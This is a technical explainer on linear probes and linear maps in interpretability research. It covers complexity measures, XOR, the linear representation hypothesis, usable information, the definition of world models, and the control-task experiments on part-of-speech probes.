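# Linear probes and linear maps as a stand-in for low complexity in neural network representations

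## Representation spaces, linear maps and what "complexity" can mean

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The list that a layer produces for a given input is a vector, the network's *representation* of the input at that layer. If the vector has 4,096 entries, every possible input corresponds to a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, the layer's *representation space*. The axes of this space come from training rather than from a designer, and a single entry often corresponds to nothing that a person could name.

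Researchers who want to know what a network has learned therefore fit a map from these vectors either to something they already understand, such as a word's part of speech or the position of an object in a picture, or to the representation space of another network. In most of this work the map has to be *linear*, meaning that it multiplies the vector by a matrix and perhaps adds a constant vector. Mathematicians call the version with the constant "affine", but probing researchers usually call both versions "linear". The restriction is meant to keep the map simple, so that a success can be credited to the network rather than to the map. But linear maps are simple in only some senses of the word.

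### Fitting the map

The standard instrument is the *probe*, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity, the *target variable*, from a network's representations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. The researcher collects inputs with known labels, runs each through the network and records the vector at one layer. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout, so the measurement cannot alter the thing it measures. On one part of the data the researcher then fits a matrix $W$ and a constant $b$ in

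$$\hat{y} = Wh + b,$$

where $h$ is the representation and $\hat{y}$ the prediction.

When the target is a number, the usual method is least squares, which picks the $W$ and $b$ with the smallest total squared error. Most researchers add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights (ridge regression), which keeps the fit stable when many activations are correlated. When the target is a category, logistic regression converts the entries of $\hat{y}$ into probabilities and picks the $W$ and $b$ that maximise the probability of the correct labels. Both problems are convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Probes should be scored on held-out examples, because a probe with enough activations to draw on can memorise its training labels. Alain and Bengio warned that its measurements would then be meaningless.

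For example, they pooled each channel of ResNet-50, an image classifier, over the image to keep the number of features manageable, then trained probes to predict the image's class from the pooled features. The probe's error rate on validation images was 99% at the input, 77% about halfway through the network and 31% at the last block.

For numerical targets the usual score is *forward R²*, the share of the target variable's variance that a linear map from the representation predicts:

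$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect prediction. A probe that always guesses the average $\bar{y}$ gets 0, and on held-out data a bad probe can fall below that. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fitted ridge regressions from the 768 activations of a vision model, DINOv3, to the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. They used half of the scenes for fitting and half for testing, and forward R² averaged 0.88. (The word "forward" distinguishes this from the opposite regression, which predicts the representation from the targets.)

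A high probe score shows that a linear map can extract the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that it does not show that the network relies on that information. A low score may mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak to extract it.

The same regression can compare two networks. The researcher feeds both networks the same inputs and replaces the labels with the second network's vectors, so that $W$ maps the first network's representation space into the second's. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list the R² of this fit among the standard similarity measures and note that it is asymmetric. If network A encodes everything that B does and more, A predicts B well but B predicts A badly. The two spaces need not have the same number of dimensions. Chen,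 Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted linear maps in both directions between smaller and larger language models, such as GPT-2 small and medium. They minimised the squared error in each direction, with an extra penalty when mapping a vector to the other space and back did not recover the original.

### Map classes

The *map class* is the set of functions considered when fitting the map. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, insist that researchers fix it in advance. If the map is unrestricted, some function will recover almost anything the input determines, so finding one is little evidence about the network. The table lists the common classes from most to least restricted. The parameter counts are for a map between two 4,096-dimensional spaces and leave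 out constants.

| Map class | What the map may do | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | Pick out one existing coordinate for each output | None, only a choice among 4,096 |
| Rotations (with reflections) | Turn or mirror the whole space, keeping all distances and angles | About 8.4 million |
| Invertible linear maps | Also stretch and shear, keeping straight lines straight and losing nothing | About 16.8 million |
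| Arbitrary linear maps | Also flatten some dimensions away | About 16.8 million |
| Small neural networks | Bend the space to a limited degree | About 0.8 million with 100 hidden units |
| Arbitrary invertible functions | Rearrange the space in any way that never merges two points | No limit |

A match is a stronger finding when the class of maps is more restricted. In Li and colleagues' example from the top of the table, a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had one neuron whose activation tracked the reviewer's sentiment. A researcher can read such a neuron directly, with hardly any fitting. A match by rotation is still a strong result, because it means two networks place the same inputs at the same distances from one another. A match by an invertible linear map is weaker, because the map can change distances and angles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The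 Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that such a map preserves which points lie on a common line and how many dimensions a subspace has.

The classes are ordered by how badly a map may distort the space, but they are not all nested. A linear map that flattens a dimension is not invertible, so it falls outside the last row. A network with 100 hidden units cannot reproduce most linear maps between 4,096-dimensional spaces, because it passes everything through 100 numbers. It also has about a twentieth as many parameters as such a linear map.

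### Five meanings of low complexity

That last comparison is a problem for anyone who equates "linear" with "simple". Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they fitted these kinds of maps between neural networks and brain recordings. In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) proposed that the field measure the complexity of maps instead of sorting them into linear and non-linear. They compared parameter count, description length and the number of examples needed as measures of complexity. Work on probes adds the size of the weights, and many arguments for linear probes implicitly rely on a fifth measure, the amount of computation.

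A map can be called simple because it has few parameters. A linear probe for one yes-or-no target in a space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 weights and a constant, while a linear map from that space to another of the same size has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, weights. Alain and Bengio found that the early layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, had a few million features each, so a single linear probe would take up gigabytes, more than the entire network. Ivanova and colleagues object that the parameter count is the same for a map that uses five features as for one that uses five hundred, if both had the same number available.

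**Short description.** Here complexity is the number of bits needed to write the map down in an agreed code. The identity map on 4,096 dimensions has 16.8 million matrix entries, but "leave everything as it is" describes it completely. Specifying one neuron takes 12 bits, while an arbitrary matrix takes about 34 megabytes at 16 bits per entry. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports a similar proposal by Voita and Titov, which scores a probe by the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. Both the probe's errors and its complexity add to that length. A weakness of this measure is that it depends on the choice of code, and a different code can change which of two maps has the shorter description.

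A map can also be called simple if it **needs few examples** to learn. This is the easiest of the five meanings to check, since a researcher can refit the map on growing amounts of data and see how the held-out score changes. Linear maps are simple in this sense when the space has few dimensions relative to the number of examples, but not otherwise. With no more examples than dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels, even random ones, unless some of the representations are exact linear combinations of others. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) contains a related proof that any similarity score unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same value for every representation with at least as many dimensions as the dataset has examples.

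**Small weights.** Suppose one coordinate varies by about 1 from input to input and another by about 0.01, and the target depends only on the second. The probe needs a weight 100 times as large as it would to read the first coordinate, so a squared penalty is 10,000 times as large, even though both maps are equally linear. Kutluozen and colleagues make the same point about directions in general, noting that a map needs large weights to recover a target from a direction along which the representation barely varies. The penalty therefore changes what the probe tests. Without it, stretching an axis makes no difference, because the weight shrinks to compensate. Yao and colleagues note that this is no longer true when squared weights are penalized. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), which presents software for probing experiments, measures the complexity of a linear probe by the nuclear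 norm of $W$ (the sum of its singular values), which is low when the matrix is small and acts along few directions. The software reports accuracy over a range of these norms.

Every linear map is simple in the sense that it takes **little computation**, just one matrix multiplication with no intermediate steps. Ivanova and colleagues describe linear readout as a stand-in for usability, because if a linear map can extract a feature, later stages need few additional computations to use it. They are wary of making this inference about brains, where a regression may pool signals from thousands of places that no single neuron could read together. Whether a linear map takes less computation than a nonlinear one also depends on what one counts. A full linear map between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions takes 16.8 million multiplications, while the product of two coordinates, which is nonlinear, takes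 one.

### AND, XOR and the choice of coordinates

A linear probe can recover AND from a representation with two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. AND is 1 only when both coordinates are 1. A straight line separates this case from the others because $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ is positive at (1,1) and negative at the other three points.

The target XOR is 1 when exactly one bit is 1, and no line separates the points where it is 1 from the points where it is 0. Suppose that $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ were positive exactly where XOR is 1. The points (1,0) and (0,1) require $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. The points (0,0) and (1,1) require $b \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$, contradicting the first sum.

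Now add a third coordinate, $x_3 = x_1x_2$. XOR becomes

$$x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3,$$

which is exact at all four points and as linear as anything could be. If the four inputs are equally common, forward R² for XOR jumps from 0 to 1. (For AND with the two original coordinates it is only 2/3, although the line classifies every case correctly. Predicting the values 0 and 1 is a stricter test than separating them, so accuracy and R² can disagree about the same representation.)

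If a network's first layer holds the two bits and its second layer holds the bits and their product, a linear probe for XOR fails on the first layer and succeeds on the second, though the second contains no additional information. A probe that could multiply coordinates would also succeed on the first layer, with the same three weights and the same overall computation, but the probe would do the multiplication instead of the network. Alain and Bengio drew the same contrast for real classifiers, where linear probes for the class do increasingly well with depth even though no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it.

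However, a network can provide useful coordinates before training. Alain and Bengio found that the random features of a small, untrained digit classifier reduced the probes' test error from 8% to 2%.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes succeed often enough that many researchers have generalized to the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that networks store features as directions or linear subspaces of representation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an image model in which one direction might correspond to furriness. The further a picture's vector extends along that direction, the furrier the thing in the picture.

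Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the present use of the term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and others and count 447 new papers that used it in 2025, against 2 in 2022. They argue that it is rarely a proper hypothesis. Known counterexamples refute the strong form, in which every feature is linear, while no counterexample could refute the weak form, in which some features are. They propose stating the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs at a time. The feature is linearly represented there if some $W$ and $b$ predict it with an average error below a stated tolerance. Whether the network uses the feature is a separate question, and answering it requires intervening on the representation. The claim needs to name the inputs because results can depend on them. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75%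 on one test of analogies solved by adding and subtracting vectors, but less than 30% on a larger one.

Even then, the direction that stores a feature can differ from the direction that reads it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear representation and linear accessibility as distinct assumptions for this reason. Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), and adds the two when both are present. Reading the first coordinate gives the amount of "cat" plus 0.6 times the amount of "happy". The probe (1, −0.75) gives the amount of "cat" exactly because it is at right angles to "happy", although the network stores neither feature along the probe's direction. Yao and colleagues count claims about the two kinds of direction as different members of a family of hypotheses. The two also respond differently to rescaling. If the scale of an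 axis doubles, the stored direction's entry on that axis doubles, and the probe's weight must halve to give the same reading.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) likewise finds no consensus on whether "linear" should mean one direction per feature or the mathematical property that features add and scale. Under Lee and colleagues' definition, a target is linearly represented in the layer and on the data tested if the forward R² is near 1. Forward R² does not measure how much of the representation the target accounts for. Kutluozen and colleagues stress that a probe can predict a target perfectly from directions that carry only a small fraction of the total variance.

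## The argument for allowing only a linear map

The usual argument for restricting a probe starts from information theory. The *mutual information* between an input $X$ and a target $Y$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the target, its uncertainty in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $X$. If half of all savannah pictures contain a lion, the question "lion or no lion?" has an entropy of one bit, and a picture that settles it carries that whole bit. The *data-processing inequality* says that no function of the picture can carry more:

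$$I(f(X);Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

The two sides are equal when $f$ loses no information about $Y$, for instance when $f$ is invertible. Each layer of a network computes a function of the input, so no layer can hold more information about $Y$ than the input does. Alain and Bengio illustrated why information content is an unhelpful way to judge a network by printing a photograph of a lion as a page of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information as the picture, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the picture.

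Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned the inequality into a theorem about BERT, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector dependent on the words around it. They assumed that BERT never gives the same vector to two different words in context. This is a mild assumption, because there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of vectors (they ignore the finite precision of computer arithmetic). BERT then has an inverse, and applying the inequality once in each direction gives, for a sentence $S$ and a linguistic property $T$,

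$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S).$$

So BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. This proof doesn't depend on training, and a BERT with random weights would almost certainly satisfy the assumption too. A perfect unrestricted probe would get the same score on the trained network, the random network and the raw sentence, so its score would measure the data rather than the network.

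### Usable information

The way out is to count only the information that a limited predictor can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, each of which takes an input (or no input) and returns a probability for every value of the target. They define the remaining uncertainty as the average surprise of the best predictor in the set,

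$$H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right],$$

and define $H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ in the same way for predictors that receive no input. The usable information is the difference:

$$I_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X).$$

The set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors has to include ones that ignore their input, so that usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, usable information equals R² times the variance of the target. Forward R² therefore already measures usable information, with linear maps as the allowed predictors.

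The XOR example from the previous section shows how a layer can increase usable information. The four inputs are equally common, so XOR has an entropy of 1 bit, and because the two input bits determine it, their mutual information with it is also 1 bit. But the best logistic regression on the two bits gives each answer a probability of one half every time, which is no better than having no input, so the usable information is 0 bits. After a layer adds the product of the two bits as a third coordinate, logistic regression can separate the cases and, with large enough weights, give the correct answer a probability arbitrarily close to 1. The usable information is then 1 bit, and the mutual information is still 1 bit.

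Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message. In principle, an encrypted message contains everything the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. A reader with ordinary language skills can get almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. Xu and colleagues describe this gain from decryption as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies usable information to testing datasets, says there is no violation, since a good feature adds no information and only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is only about wording, because the inequality still holds for mutual information and does not cover limited observers. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the more general complaint that Shannon's theory and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces some data) both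 assume observers with unlimited computing power.

Restricting the predictors also makes information easier to estimate. Mutual information between high-dimensional variables is hard to estimate, but for linear predictors with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error is, with high probability, below a limit inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. Four times as much data therefore halves the limit.

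### Who did the computing?

Unlike mutual information, usable information depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. This makes factoring a good test of the claim that when a linear probe succeeds, the network, rather than the probe, did the computation.

Suppose a network receives a large number $n = pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are primes and $p$ is the smaller, and a researcher fits a linear probe for the remainder of $p$ on division by 3. Since $n$ determines $p$, the answer is already in the input. Adding up the digits of $n$ is a quick way to find the remainder of $n$, but this barely helps with the remainder of $p$. If $n$ leaves a remainder of 1, then $p$ and $q$ either both leave 1 or both leave 2. If $n$ leaves 2, one prime leaves 1 and the other leaves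 2, but this does not reveal which prime is smaller. Anyone who cannot factor $n$ can therefore do little better than guess whether $p$ leaves 1 or 2.

If the probe is still correct on numbers built from primes that were absent from its fitting data, the network must have done nearly all of the extensive computation required, because the probe computes only a weighted sum. If the probe were itself a large network, its success would not show which of the two had learned to factor.

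The conclusion is only about the amount of computation. The network may not use remainders on division by 3. It may hold some other quantity, such as $p$ itself in a convenient code, from which the remainder follows. The inference also requires the target to be hard to compute for the inputs tested. If every $n$ in the test came from the same twenty primes, a memorised list would be enough, and if the target were whether $n$ is odd, the last digit would determine the answer.

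Identifying parts of speech, object positions and board states is much easier than factoring, and nobody has proved how much computation it takes. For such targets, a researcher has to check whether an equally simple map would have worked on the raw input.

### A definition of "world model"

Li and colleagues built that check into the fullest statement of the argument, their definition of what it takes for a network to contain a model of the world. They split the network at one layer, so that $f_1$ takes the input to the representation and $f_2$ takes the representation to the output, and arrange the parts in a diagram:

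$$\begin{array}{ccccc} X & \xrightarrow{\;f_1\;} & Z & \xrightarrow{\;f_2\;} & Y \\ {\scriptstyle \alpha}\,\big\uparrow & & \big\downarrow\,{\scriptstyle g} & & \\ W & \xrightarrow{\;\varphi\;} & M & & \end{array}$$

Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner.

| Symbol | Role | In the robot |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | The world | The real living room |
| $\alpha$ | Observation of the world | The camera |
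| $X$ | Input data | The camera image |
| $Z$ | Representation space at one layer | Activations of the control network |
| $Y$ | Output | Signals to the motors |
| $M$ | The world model | The robot's state on a floor plan |
| $\varphi$ | Map from the world to the model | Simplifying the room to the floor plan |
| $g$ | Map from the representation to the model | The probe |

The layer contains the world model $M$ if the diagram commutes, meaning that both routes from $W$ to $M$ give the same result:

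$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

In practice Li and colleagues accept a good approximation. They require both $\varphi$ and the probe $g$ to come from a class of simple functions chosen beforehand. If $\varphi$ could be anything, the definition would be empty, because one could pick any readout $g$, define $\varphi$ as the function of the world that $g$ produces, and call the result a model. Simplicity is harder to define for $\varphi$, since the real world has no agreed mathematical form. They suggest allowing functions a person can understand, which in practice often means asking human labellers.

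Under this definition, good performance is not evidence that a program has a model. A program could play tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table, and Li and colleagues see no point in saying that it has a model of the game.

They call a world model **learned** only if no equally simple map recovers it from the input. If $g$ is linear, there must be no linear $h$ on $X$ with $h = g \circ f_1$. XOR passes this test in the example above because a linear map can recover it from the second layer but not from the input bits. AND, treated as a yes-or-no target, fails because a line already separates its true and false cases in the input.

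This condition rules out more than one might expect. Take a table that counts how often each word in a large collection of text appears near every other word. Researchers have admired word vectors like those of GloVe because some directions in the space correspond to gender or to the relation between a country and its capital, and it is tempting to credit the training procedure. But the counts already contain a rough linear model of these relations. GloVe's creators included a baseline that simply projects the counts onto a few directions of high variance, and Li and colleagues describe its results as remarkably close to those of the final model. A network that received such counts as its input would therefore not have learned the relation between countries and capitals merely because a linear probe found it inside. (The restriction to a few directions is important. A full row of counts has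 so many entries that some linear map would fit almost any target of moderate size.)

Li and colleagues apply the same caution to a 2023 finding by Gurnee and Tegmark, who read places and dates linearly from the representations of language models. They argue that more work is needed before calling that a learned model. It is not obvious what that work should be. A language model receives a sequence of words, not a table of counts, so there is no single natural input on which to fit the rival linear map.

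Their other example comes from physics. The state of a swinging pendulum consists of two numbers, its angle and its speed. A theorem by Takens implies that, for almost any way of measuring one number at regular intervals, five successive measurements determine the full state through a smooth invertible map. (For a state of $n$ numbers, $2n+1$ measurements are enough.) If any smooth invertible map is allowed, a network that predicts the next measurement might seem to have discovered the hidden state when it has only kept its last five inputs. The theorem does not guarantee a linear map, so a linear probe for the angle and speed could fail on the raw measurements and succeed on a later layer.

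Comparing linear maps from the input and the layer is also harder when the two have very different numbers of dimensions, because a linear map on the larger space has more parameters to fit. Li and colleagues suggest replacing $f_1$ with a random function into the same space. If a simple map recovers the target equally well from the random function's output, training has not made the target easier to recover.

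Two more conditions concern the output. A world model is *emergent* if no simple map recovers it from $Y$, which excludes cases where the task requires the information, such as finding sentiment inside a network trained to report sentiment. It is *causal* if changing it changes the output in the way the model predicts. The neuron that tracked sentiment in Amazon reviews met the causal condition, since the network wrote positive text when researchers fixed the neuron's activation at one value and negative text when they fixed it at another.

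### Why linear maps in particular

Nothing so far singles out linear maps. Li and colleagues would also allow single neurons, or two-layer networks with a limited number of hidden units. The main reason for choosing linear maps is the way networks themselves compute. A unit in the next layer calculates

$$\sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the current representation and $\sigma$ a fixed nonlinear function. The part inside the brackets has exactly the form of a linear probe. If a linear probe can recover a target, a single unit in the next layer could receive that target as its input, with no steps in between. If recovering the target takes a curved map, the next layer would need several units, and a later layer would have to combine them. A biological neuron also roughly adds up weighted inputs, which is why neuroscientists use the same argument.

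The last layer of a classifier is a linear map followed by a conversion to probabilities, so training directly pushes the final representation towards being linearly separable. Alain and Bengio regard the linear separability of earlier layers as a by-product.

Some researchers go further and argue that networks are almost linear inside. They cite several kinds of circumstantial evidence. People merge image generators by averaging the weights, and the merged model works. Erasing one linear subspace often removes a concept, and adding a vector often changes behaviour as intended. The nonlinear functions in common use are also close to linear. ReLU, for instance, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, has more trouble with strongly nonlinear functions, so the solutions it finds may tend to be smoother.

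Networks cannot be completely linear, since a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single matrix. Researchers also create a selection effect by looking for linear structure with linear tools and treating the rest as noise. Some of that noise may be nonlinear structure they cannot recognise.

### Why training would produce linear structure

A theory of why features end up as directions would better justify the linear choice. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) solved a small case exactly in *How are linear representations learned?*. Each of their pictures shows a square or a circle, in red or blue. Subtracting a layer's average representation of red circles from that of red squares gives a "shape" vector for red things, and the same subtraction for blue things gives another. Their measure, *abstraction*, is the cosine of the angle between these two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the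 same way, which matches a common formal definition of a linear representation, and 0 when they are at right angles.

This test is stricter than requiring a high probe score. For example, a layer might have three coordinates, for shape, colour and their product, with shape and colour each coded as +1 or −1. A linear probe fitted on all four kinds of picture can classify shape perfectly from the first coordinate. But the shape vector is (2, 0, 2) for red things and (2, 0, −2) for blue things, so abstraction is 0. A probe that takes its direction from the red pictures gives every blue picture a score of exactly 0, so it cannot classify their shapes. The product coordinate makes XOR readable but also prevents the probe from transferring from red to blue.

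Yang and colleagues accordingly treat the product as noise. Let $\nu$ be the strength of the product component relative to the shape component. Abstraction, written here as $a$, is then $(1-\nu)/(1+\nu)$. For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, they derive the value at the end of training from the noise in the inputs, $\nu_x$, and in the training targets, $\nu_y$:

$$a_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}.$$

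If the inputs have no abstraction ($\nu_x = 1$) and the targets have an abstraction of 0.6 ($\nu_y = 0.25$), the trained layer ends with an abstraction of 1/3. If either the inputs or the targets are free of noise, it ends at 1. Depth brings the last hidden layer closer to the targets, so with six hidden layers the data in the first example would give about 0.53. Small starting weights also help when shape is the stronger component of the data overall, because they let abstraction rise close to 1 during training and stay there for a long time before it falls to its final value. A network whose training is stopped early could therefore look more linear than the formula predicts.

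The nonlinearity itself does not make representations more abstract. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide layers, leaky ReLU (which includes ReLU) and the S-shaped error function each multiply abstraction by a factor between 0 and 1. To test this on real models, they replaced GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, with the identity function in the block just before the layer they measured. In the vision model DINOv3, abstraction for shape improved or stayed the same at every layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model, abstraction improved for all 18 bilingual concepts they tried, such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish translation. Probes generalised at least as well for 17 of the 18, though the average gain was only about one percentage point.

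This makes it hard to argue that near-linear functions like ReLU create the linear structure. They may just leave it mostly intact. Networks still need the nonlinearity to compute functions like XOR. The exact solutions also rest on strong assumptions, including symmetric data and an output layer that is always at its optimum. Small image networks that violated these assumptions matched the predictions about depth and starting weights only qualitatively.

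*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) derives linear structure from a preference for simple solutions. The paper codes every variable as +1 or −1, so any function can be written as a weighted sum of products of its inputs. It measures a function's complexity by its *degree*, the number of inputs in the longest product. XOR, the product of two inputs, has degree 2. In the paper's model, hidden variables generate the data, and the network learns the solution with the lowest total degree over all its stages.

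With a single task, such a network gains nothing by recovering the hidden variables first, because a direct solution is never more complex. With many tasks, recovering the variables can reduce the total complexity because every task can share them, but this depends on the tasks. If the tasks are a uniform sample of all possible functions, every representation that keeps the necessary information is equally good on average. If simple functions of the hidden variables are even slightly more common than in such a sample, then in the limit of many tasks the best solution recovers each variable exactly, apart from its order and sign. Reordering and flipping signs are the degree-1 transformations in this setting, the counterpart of linear maps.

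The theorem requires some tasks whose answer is a single hidden variable, although Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this condition is often unnecessary. It also assumes that the network is biased toward low degree, and they show that the result can fail with an unsuitable architecture. In both theories, linear structure depends on the data and the tasks, so neither gives a reason to expect it for every feature.

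### Should one use the best available probe?

Pimentel and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the data-processing inequality. If probing means estimating how much information a representation contains, any probe gives an estimate that is too low, apart from sampling error:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

where $R$ is the representation and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the average surprise of probe $q$. The gap is the probe's own error. A better probe closes it, so one should always choose the best probe available, however complex. On this view it makes no sense to worry that the probe has "just learned the task", because learning the task from a representation and finding the information in it are the same thing.

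They followed their own advice in tests on eleven languages, training 50 deep networks for each estimate and keeping the best. The baseline was fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For English parts of speech, BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits of uncertainty out of 3.61, and fastText's left 0.39. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and never by more than 9% of the total uncertainty. For grammatical relations between words, it did better in all eleven, by at most about 12%.

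In theory, BERT's vectors cannot do worse than fastText's in this comparison, because a BERT vector determines which word it came from and therefore determines that word's fastText vector. Yet in Turkish, BERT's vectors left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and fastText's left only 0.23. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data. So the experiment ended up measuring how easily a probe can extract information, although it was designed to ignore this.

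They also concede that, with perfect probes, probing would teach us about language and nothing about the representation. They recommend that the field work on defining "ease of extraction", and they note in a footnote that Xu and colleagues may already have done so. I think this concession answers the objection. Their proof shows that mutual information is the wrong quantity for studying a network, and usable information is a reasonable candidate for the right one. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) also argue, in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, that the distinction between a representation that encodes linguistic knowledge and a probe that learns the task is valid in information-theoretic terms. Control tasks and description length, both used in the part-of-speech experiments, are attempts to measure that distinction.

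The advice to use the best probe is still right for some purposes. A hospital that wants to know whether anyone could recover a diagnosis from stored representations should try the most powerful probe it can build.

### Is linear an arbitrary place to stop?

Usable information is defined relative to a class of predictors, but the definition works for any class. The class could include products of two coordinates, or networks with ten hidden units. Counting layers doesn't settle the choice either, because, as Pimentel and colleagues note, a network with a single hidden layer can represent practically any function if the layer is wide enough. Ivanova and colleagues reviewed the usual reasons for fitting maps to brain data and concluded that few of them require linearity. Some goals need no restriction on the map, others need a particular nonlinear map, and for the rest, linearity is only a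 proxy for low complexity.

The good arguments for allowing only a linear map support a narrower claim than "linear means simple". The restriction limits the probe to what one unit of the next layer could receive directly. It also makes the fit convex and lets everyone who uses the same class compare results.

Li and colleagues propose fitting the same class of maps to the raw input as well. This removes some of the arbitrariness, because a more powerful class raises both scores, but the result still depends on the class chosen. The layer that adds the product of two bits counts as having learned XOR if the maps must be linear, but as having learned nothing if they may multiply two coordinates, because the input then already scores perfectly.

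## Part-of-speech probes: how much a linear probe can learn by itself

Testing a language probe on held-out sentences is a weak check on whether it has merely memorised its labels, because the same words occur in the training and test sentences. A probe that has memorised "equipment" as a noun will label that word correctly in almost any new sentence, even if the representations contain nothing about nouns in general. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a part-of-speech probe's score could come from such memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

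The probes took their input from ELMo, a 2018 language model. ELMo first gives each word a vector that ignores context, then processes the sentence in both directions through two more layers, each with 1,024 activations per word. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which annotators gave every word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The probes were trained on about 40,000 sentences, or 950,000 words.

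### Random tags for every word

Hewitt and Liang built a second task, the *control task*, from the same sentences. For each distinct word in the vocabulary they drew one of the 45 tags at random, with the frequencies the tags have in real text, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "run" draws the tag for adverbs, it counts as an adverb in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only succeed by recognising the word and recalling its tag. On words absent from the training data it has to guess. The *selectivity* of a probe is the difference between its two scores:

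$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}.$$

The table gives their results, in percent, for ELMo's first contextual layer. The weight counts are calculated from the layer sizes and exclude constants. A linear probe of rank 10 first compresses the 1,024 activations into ten weighted sums, then computes all 45 scores from those sums.

| Probe | Weights | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
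|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46,000 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 10,700 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 1.07 million | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 10,700 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 2.07 million | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 10,800 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The six probes' accuracies differ by at most 0.3 points on real tags but by almost 30 on random tags, so real-tag accuracy is a very poor indicator of how much a probe could have memorised. The linear probes are the most selective, which is good evidence for restricting probes to linear ones.

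In this experiment, you can tell more about a probe's selectivity from whether it is linear than from how many weights it has. The rank-10 linear probe and the probe with one layer of ten hidden units both have 10,690 weights. The only difference is that the second replaces negative intermediate sums with zero, yet it scores 16.6 points higher on random tags. It also scores higher on them than the full linear probe, which has more than four times as many weights. One sentence in the paper gives 45 hidden units instead of ten, which would mean about 48,000 weights, still close to the number in the full linear probe.

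Other ways of restraining a probe had mixed results. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, was the most popular method at the time, but at a rate of 0.4 it made the multi-layer part-of-speech probes slightly less selective. Cutting the training data to a tenth or a hundredth made part-of-speech probes more selective. Hewitt and Liang take this to mean that a probe needs fewer examples to learn the real task than a list of arbitrary tags.

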